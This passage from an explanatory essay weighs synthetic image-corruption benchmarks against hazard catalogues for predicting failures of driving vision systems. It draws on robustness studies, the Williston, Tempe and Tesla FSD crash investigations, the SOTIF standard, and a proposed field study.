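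Whether the artificial weather caused the reversals is much less clear. The two parts of the benchmark use different videos and questions, and He and colleagues attribute the reversals to a broader shift between the two sets. Cosmos-Reason2 might be better at the questions in the real set regardless of the weather.

Scores on the clean versions of the damaged videos partly show what the damage changed, although the benchmark's main results include clean scores only for driving and daily-life videos combined. MiniCPM-V 4.5 led the smaller Cosmos-Reason2 by 2.2 points on the clean videos and 2.3 points on the damaged ones. The damage barely changed this lead, so the reversal in real conditions must come mostly from something else. Gemma 4 led the larger Cosmos-Reason2 by 1.1 points on clean videos and 3.0 points on damaged ones, so the artificial damage moved that comparison further from the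 result in real conditions.

The reversals are also exceptions. The 23 models form 253 pairs, and the average score under the four artificial driving conditions puts 214 of them (85%) in the same order as the real videos do. The clean scores do about as well, ordering 215 pairs correctly.

The correlations point the same way:

- **Artificial driving conditions and real conditions:** 0.86
- **Clean videos and real conditions:** 0.88
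- **Clean videos and artificial driving conditions:** 0.98

With these values, the partial correlation between the artificial and real scores is about zero. Once the clean scores are known, the scores under artificial rain, snow, night and fog don't help predict which model will do better in real conditions. The estimate is rough because it uses only 23 models, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.4. The clean and corrupted scores are so similar that the corrupted scores can add little to what the clean scores already explain.

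This result doesn't carry over directly to segmentation, where noise or snow can separate models with nearly equal clean scores. But it shows that a correlation higher than the 0.759 that Agnihotri and colleagues found can come entirely from the models' general ability.

In a more direct experiment, also in GRAPE-Bench, He and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the artificially damaged videos. Its accuracy on the real ones rose from 76.7% to 81.1%, with gains in all four conditions. The model must therefore have learned something useful for real driving, but it may have been how to answer this type of question rather than how to see through rain. The main results don't include a model trained on the clean versions of the same videos, which would separate the two explanations.

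The most informative results on ranking come from varying how the model was trained. Two versions had almost the same accuracy on held-out artificial videos, 87.4% and 87.3%, but scored 75.0% and 81.8% respectively in real conditions. The weaker version was trained with a larger step size and did worse in real conditions than the model did before any training. Training longer at this step size raised its artificial score from 85.7% to 87.4% but lowered its real score from 77.8% to 75.0%.

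These versions share a design and were tested on the same real questions, so differences between the test sets can't explain the gap between the versions. A buyer who had only the scores on artificial damage would have had no reason to prefer the better version. This problem applies mainly to models trained on the same kinds of damage the test uses, which ImageNet-C's rules forbid. But makers of commercial models don't always disclose their training data, so a buyer may not know whether a model was trained this way.

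### Camera-based positioning

Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) means building a map of the surroundings while tracking one's own position in it. Monocular SLAM does this with a single camera. In *Failure or Drift?*, published in August 2026, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper ask whether tests with artificial damage favour the same SLAM system as tests in real weather. Agnihotri and Keuper also worked on the segmentation study with ACDC.

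The researchers corrupted one driving sequence in 115 ways and tested three systems on it: ORB-SLAM2, an older system that follows distinctive points from frame to frame, and DPVO and DROID-SLAM, which use neural networks. The main score is the typical distance in metres between the estimated and true positions along the route, after the two paths are aligned.

The ranking of the two neural systems depended on the type of corruption. DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 comparisons with ordinary image corruptions, such as noise or a change in brightness, but DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in all 33 comparisons with corruptions that depend on the shape of the scene. The route and the correct answers were the same throughout, so the type of corruption must account for the change in ranking.

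*SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports a very strong correlation between object detectors' average scores under flat and three-dimensional corruptions. It advises researchers to save time by using only the flat ones, but that advice doesn't extend to SLAM.

Thomas and colleagues then compared three artificial conditions with real recordings of rain, winter and evening from the 4Seasons dataset. Each artificial condition combines two corruptions, and its result is an average over five severity levels.

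| Real condition | Artificial version | Better system, artificial | Better system, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rain and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 18.0 m | DROID-SLAM, by 16.4 m |
| Winter | Fog and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 2.3 m | DROID-SLAM, by 5.2 m |
| Evening | Brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 5.5 m | DPVO, by 10.9 m |

The artificial test picked the right system in two cases out of three, but with only two systems to choose from, random guessing would do at least as well half the time. The close match in metres for rain is probably also a coincidence, since the routes and cameras were different.

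The failure in the evening may have occurred because changing the brightness and contrast of the whole picture doesn't reproduce headlights, sensor noise or the blur from longer exposures. The route could also be responsible. Even on undamaged recordings, DPVO was much better on one route and DROID-SLAM on another, and the researchers ran each condition only once.

Failed attempts also complicate any ranking. ORB-SLAM2 returned a usable path in only 62 of 101 attempts on damaged sequences, while the two neural systems always returned a path, often with errors of more than 100 metres. Leaving the failures out of the average makes ORB-SLAM2 look better than it is, but counting them as the worst possible error ignores the advantage of a detectable failure. A car can switch to another sensor if it detects that it has lost its position, but it may carry on if it has a plausible, wrong position.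 Thomas and colleagues therefore report failures and errors separately. They recommend synthetic corruptions for diagnosing weaknesses and advise against using them to forecast errors in the field, a more cautious position than the segmentation study took a year earlier.

### Hazard-tagged scores

These results give little support to hazard catalogues, whose scores have not been tested in the same way. None of the works cited here compares model rankings on images tagged with a hazard with rankings on an independent set of images from real bad conditions.

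WildDash needs such a test even though it consists of real photographs, because a model's score on a few dark photographs could be a poor guide to its score on other dark photographs. By Sakaridis and colleagues' count, the first version contained only 10 images of fog, 13 of night, 13 of rain and 26 of snow. The summary table of hazard impacts on the WildDash website covers three models, which is also too few to show whether two tests rank models alike. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated tests would give the same ranking one time in six.

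Researchers could start by scoring the 26 segmentation models from the ACDC comparison on the WildDash 2 images rated "high" for particles or underexposure. They could then check whether the resulting ranking is closer to the ranking on ACDC's fog or night images than the ranking on corrupted Cityscapes images is. Any models already trained on WildDash or ACDC images would need retraining without them.

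Such a study would need the same control for clean accuracy. Strong models would probably lead on both sets of photographs, and the resulting agreement might be credited to the hazard tags even if any set of street scenes would have produced it. WildDash's impact score partly controls for clean accuracy because it measures relative loss. The study could therefore compare the impact of underexposure with each model's relative loss at night, but it would also need a daytime score from the same streets. ACDC has a matching image in good conditions for every adverse one, but its 2021 description mentions detailed labels only for the adverse images. The matching images would need their own labels because the cars and pedestrians had moved between the two drives along the route.

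## Which approach better anticipates failures in the field

No published study seems to have compared results from either a hazard catalogue or a corruption suite with later failures in vehicles in use. That comparison is needed to find out whether either test predicts such failures, because a model can do badly on test pictures, even photographs of real fog, without ever causing an accident, or do well on them and fail on the road for another reason.

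The studies that come closest to answering this question concern corruptions and changes in conditions. Agnihotri and colleagues compared scores on corrupted images with scores on other photographs, and Thomas and colleagues used recorded drives. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) examines how robust object detection is to occlusion, vandalism and bad weather, but checks its findings against test vehicle data only qualitatively.

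HAZOP has a better precedent in the process industry. In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy evaluated HAZOP and three other methods using 51 descriptions of disturbances and accidents collected from seven Finnish plants and 18 from a data bank. A dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, also checked HAZOP against actual accidents and examined how far analysts agreed when they studied the same object independently. It describes such evaluations as quite uncommon.

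Without a study of this kind for computer vision, accident records are the next best evidence. Famous crashes are not a representative sample of failures, but their records show what a test would have needed to detect.

### Williston: a trailer across the road

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, examined the car's data. Its investigator, Habib, reported in *Investigation PE 16-007* that the car was in Autopilot mode, that its emergency braking system neither warned nor braked, and that the driver did nothing to avoid the collision.

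Tesla said the white trailer had disappeared into the bright sky behind it, according to Overdrive's *DOT report on fatal 2016 Tesla crash with tractor-trailer*. If so, low contrast caused a perception failure, which both a hazard catalogue and a corruption suite cover. But the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major accidents in the US, attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention after relying too much on the automation, in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

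Engineers had also designed the emergency braking systems of that period mainly to prevent rear-end collisions, so the systems might not have braked for a crossing trailer even if it had stood out clearly against the sky.

A similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019 supports this. Another Tesla drove under a crossing trailer, but shortly before sunrise, so a bright sky can't have been the reason. The NTSB again blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation. It added that the system's design had contributed, and that Tesla had not restricted the system to its intended conditions.

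### Tempe: a pedestrian with a changing label

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the road was dry and lit by street lamps. The car also had sensors besides its cameras that didn't depend on daylight, so poor vision in the dark doesn't seem to be enough to explain the crash.

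IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the radar detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, and the lidar (a laser scanner) detected her soon after. For the next five seconds, the software alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane in the car's direction. It could not classify her as a pedestrian because it used that class only near crosswalks. Streetsblog USA (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the system's design had no "consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

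The car detected the pedestrian in time but misclassified her, and the wrong labels made it mispredict her path. The system lacked the class it needed because of a design decision. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to intervene but was looking at a phone, which the NTSB considered the probable cause of the crash.

A score on separate images would reveal little about failures that depend on earlier frames. Thomas and colleagues make a related point about positioning systems, in which one wrong match between frames can alter all later estimates. Uber's software also depended on its outputs from a moment earlier.

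### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The official record most relevant to this dispute concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies entirely on cameras and requires driver supervision. NHTSA began investigating it in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

By March 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes. The alleged defect is that FSD doesn't detect when its vision has deteriorated and doesn't warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect the poor conditions or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

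A vision system that loses a vehicle in glare has made a perception error, but it may also have failed to recognise the glare and alert the driver. Most vision benchmarks don't measure this second failure, which is one of self-monitoring.

The timing of a warning can matter more than a few points of accuracy. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle, and the alert comes 60 metres away, two seconds before impact at that speed. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers 45 metres before braking begins. Braking at 7 metres per second squared over the last 15 metres reduces its speed only to about 26 metres per second (95 km/h). To stop in time, the driver would have needed the alert at about 109 metres.

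Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the work, although the regulator doesn't say so. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if those cars had had it.

In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). It sent Tesla 24 further questions in July. The answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight questions, including the one about the details of each crash. The investigation still appears to be open in early December 2026, with no recall.

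In the letter *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for both kinds of evidence. It asks how many training and test examples show fog, glare or dust, which is much like checking a dataset against a hazard catalogue. It also asks for the maximum distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with measured parameters such as visibility range. This resembles a corruption test with severity levels in physical units.

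Two other investigations of Tesla are less useful for comparing vision tests because neither can yet be counted as a perception failure. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year-old case on unexpected braking in 695,000 vehicles, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). The other case, which began in October 2025, concerns traffic violations and links 58 incidents to FSD (Electrek, 2026). A car might run a red light because it doesn't see the light or because its planning software makes a bad decision, and the available records don't establish which happened.

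### Would either kind of test have exposed the faults?

The table lists the closest match for each crash record. The matches are original judgements, and the investigators made no such comparison.

| Case | Closest catalogue entry | Closest corruption | What a test might have exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | 61: large light source lowers contrast | Contrast | Trouble with pale objects, if Tesla's account is right |
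| Tempe | Algorithm location: incomplete model of the world | None | With a catalogue, perhaps the missing pedestrian class |
| Tesla, glare | 45: part of the image overexposed | Brightness, loosely | Lost vehicles |
| Tesla, fog and dust | 254: tiny particles scatter light | Fog | Lost vehicles |

The catalogue seems to do better because it has an entry for every row, but its match for Williston is a little forced. The more obvious entry, for a light source in front of the camera, doesn't fit because the car was heading east in the afternoon, with the sun behind it. The entry for Tempe, "incomplete model of the world", could describe almost any mistake that software makes.

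Among corruption tests, ImageNet-P comes closest to the Tempe failure, because it measures how often a model's answer changes between similar frames. It would have given developers a reason to investigate unstable labels in general. However, it tests only camera images, and corrupting those images, however severely, would not have revealed that the software recognised pedestrians only near crosswalks.

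Neither kind of test, as researchers normally score it, would have exposed the late warnings in the Tesla crashes. WildDash gives credit for marking a confusing area as unknown, but it uses single images, so it cannot measure a delay. A tester could use a corruption program to add gradually thickening fog to a recorded drive and, knowing exactly when the fog began, measure how long the system took to alert the driver. The hazard catalogue would still help testers choose conditions such as dust and low sun, which the standard corruption suite lacks.

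### Why a long list matches almost anything

The original CV-HAZOP list has 947 entries, many of them broad. Suppose each entry has only a 1 in 200 chance of seeming to fit a given accident by coincidence. If the entries were independent, the chance of finding at least one match would be

1 − 0.995^947 = 99%

With fifteen corruptions and the same odds, the chance of a match would be 7%. Real entries overlap, so the exact figure means little, but an analyst who knows what happened will nearly always find an entry that fits in a long list.

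Looking for causes after an accident is a good use of hazard analysis, and *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) recommends using crash recordings this way. But matching a fault to an entry in a hazard list after the accident is not evidence that the list would have led anyone to the fault beforehand.

To judge a list as a forecast, one also has to count the conditions on it that cause no failures. Imagine that testers have defined 1,000 driving conditions, and that 20 of them lead to failures over the following year. A useful measure is lift, which compares the failure rate among the listed conditions with the rate among all conditions:

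lift = (failing conditions on the list / all conditions on the list) / (all failing conditions / all conditions)

A lift of 1 is no better than choosing at random. The numbers in the table are invented.

| List | Conditions listed | Failing conditions named | Hit rate | False alarms | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full catalogue | 950 | 20 | 100% | 930 | 1.05 |
| Corruption suite | 50 | 5 | 25% | 45 | 5 |
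| Catalogue cut to 50 by experts | 50 | 8 | 40% | 42 | 8 |

The full catalogue includes all 20 failures, but this is weak evidence that it anticipates them well, because a list of 950 conditions drawn at random would include 19 on average, and all 20 about 35% of the time. A team that had time for only 50 tests and picked them at random from the catalogue would find about one failing condition, compared with five using the corruption suite.

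The suite would also miss 15 of the 20, which could be disastrous if low sun were one of them. Lift doesn't account for how serious each failure is, so it can't be the only measure. The full catalogue might still be useful as a list to discuss before anyone decides what to leave out.

In this example, the best results come from experts who shorten the catalogue well, but it is uncertain whether real experts can do that. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, question whether expert judgements of safety risk deserve the confidence people place in them. Adding experts and combining their opinions with formal methods makes an analysis seem more trustworthy but does not necessarily make it more accurate. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that HAZOP suffers from a combinatorial explosion when analysts consider too many deviations, and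 that its success depends greatly on the people doing it.

### What the safety standards ask for

International standards already ask carmakers for evidence about such conditions, although researchers haven't settled the question. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even though no component has broken. One of its main concepts is the triggering condition, which *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) defines in simplified form as a specific condition of a scenario that starts a reaction in the system that contributes to hazardous behaviour.

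A triggering condition causes harm by activating a weakness the system already has, called a functional insufficiency. In the paper's example, a car's radar has a field of view that is too narrow for bends. This doesn't matter on a straight road, but the car is late to detect a slower vehicle ahead on a bend, which is the triggering condition. By the same reasoning, the insufficiency in Tempe was the rule about crosswalks, and the triggering condition was a person crossing elsewhere.

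*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists glare, weather, unusual road users and electromagnetic interference as triggering conditions. A hazard catalogue can supply many such conditions, but each is only a candidate until someone shows that it affects the system being tested.

Corruption programs help test whether a suspected condition affects performance. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) proposes running a driving function with and without a potential triggering condition. If performance differs, the condition is confirmed, and testers can look for the threshold at which it starts to affect performance. A corruption suite makes the same comparison on matched images.

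*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) points out that triggering conditions need units, boundary values, a way to measure the true value, and statistics on how often they occur in the real world. Neither CV-HAZOP nor ImageNet-C supplies these, but weather records, maintenance reports and recordings of normal driving could provide some.

The standard also covers hazards that nobody has listed yet. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* acknowledges that no manual list can be complete, because the real world has an infinite number of triggering conditions. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) searches driving data for new ones. It uses a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different conditions and errors depend on one another. Experts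 examine scenes picked out by a statistical test and add any new condition they find to the network.

When the experts added traffic density to the network, the number of scenes picked out for missed objects fell by roughly 25%. Adding occlusion reduced it by about 50%. The experts could have saved some work by starting with a catalogue of visual hazards, since any such catalogue would have included occlusion. But a catalogue could not have shown that occlusion mattered to this particular system, as the data did.

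ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles and builds on the earlier standards. It calls for manufacturers to set safety requirements for the AI, justify their choice of training and test data, support their safety case with evidence, and keep monitoring the system after release. A catalogue could help justify the choice of data, and a corruption suite could provide some of the test evidence, but neither provides the records from the road that monitoring requires.

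ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention. Driver inattention contributed to the crashes at both Williston and Delray Beach, and no image test addresses it.

### A study that could settle the dispute

A fair comparison would require both approaches to predict failures before they happen. One team would use a hazard catalogue and another a corruption suite to examine the same vision system, and each would publish a ranked list of, say, 50 conditions in which it expected the most failures per kilometre. Both teams would need the same budget, and neither could change its list later. They would also have to describe each condition precisely enough that field data could show the prediction to be wrong. For example, they would write "low sun within 15 degrees of the direction of travel" rather than "difficult light", which fits too many cases.

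Two more lists would be worth adding, one from the combined method of Hu and colleagues and one from experienced drivers who have used neither approach. If the drivers' list predicted failures as well as the catalogue, a year of expert analysis would be hard to justify.

The study would then follow a fleet of vehicles and record every failure that met a definition fixed in advance. Coders would describe the visible conditions and decide whether the fault lay in perception, planning, the warning to the driver or the driver's supervision. They should not see the lists, or they would be tempted to choose descriptions that match. Other people would check these descriptions against the lists, along with descriptions of ordinary drives as decoys. A list that matched 95% of the failures and 93% of the decoys would barely distinguish failures from ordinary drives.

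*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a model for the coding rules. It compares crashes of automated vehicles with those of human drivers. Coders must ignore which company operates a vehicle and whether it is automated, and they must quote the words in the crash report that support their decision. The rules also guard against misleading clues. For example, coders cannot assume that an automated vehicle was seriously damaged because it was towed from the scene, since operators sometimes tow such vehicles as a matter of policy.

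Public records would not be enough for this work. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes how redactions in the federal records limit what outsiders can learn. The manufacturer's data can also have gaps. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA thinks may have led to under-reporting.

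The study must also record exposure, meaning how far the vehicles drove in each condition. Suppose a fleet has 30 failures in a million kilometres of clear weather and six in 20,000 kilometres of glare. Clear weather accounts for five times as many failures, but the failure rate in glare is ten times as high, at 300 per million kilometres. US manufacturers must file crash reports, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) objects on these grounds to using them to compare risk. The reports help to identify incidents, but their number also depends on how many vehicles are on the road and where they drive.

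If one list included 60% of the failures and the other 40%, the study would need about 100 failures to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Nine crashes would be far too few, because a list that included six of them could have a true hit rate anywhere between about 35% and 88%.

Since serious crashes are rare, researchers would probably have to include near misses and moments when a driver took over. California publishes reports of these takeovers (disengagements) for automated test vehicles. These reports would provide more cases, but a cautious driver takes over sooner than a relaxed one, so researchers would need the recordings to judge whether the system was failing.

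A manufacturer already has most of the necessary data, and a regulator can demand it. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA requests monthly mileage for each driving mode, along with video and the software version for each crash. It doesn't request mileage by weather or glare, but researchers could estimate that from the vehicles' logs. Time, place and direction of travel are enough to calculate where the sun was relative to the car, and weather records would show whether clouds probably covered it.
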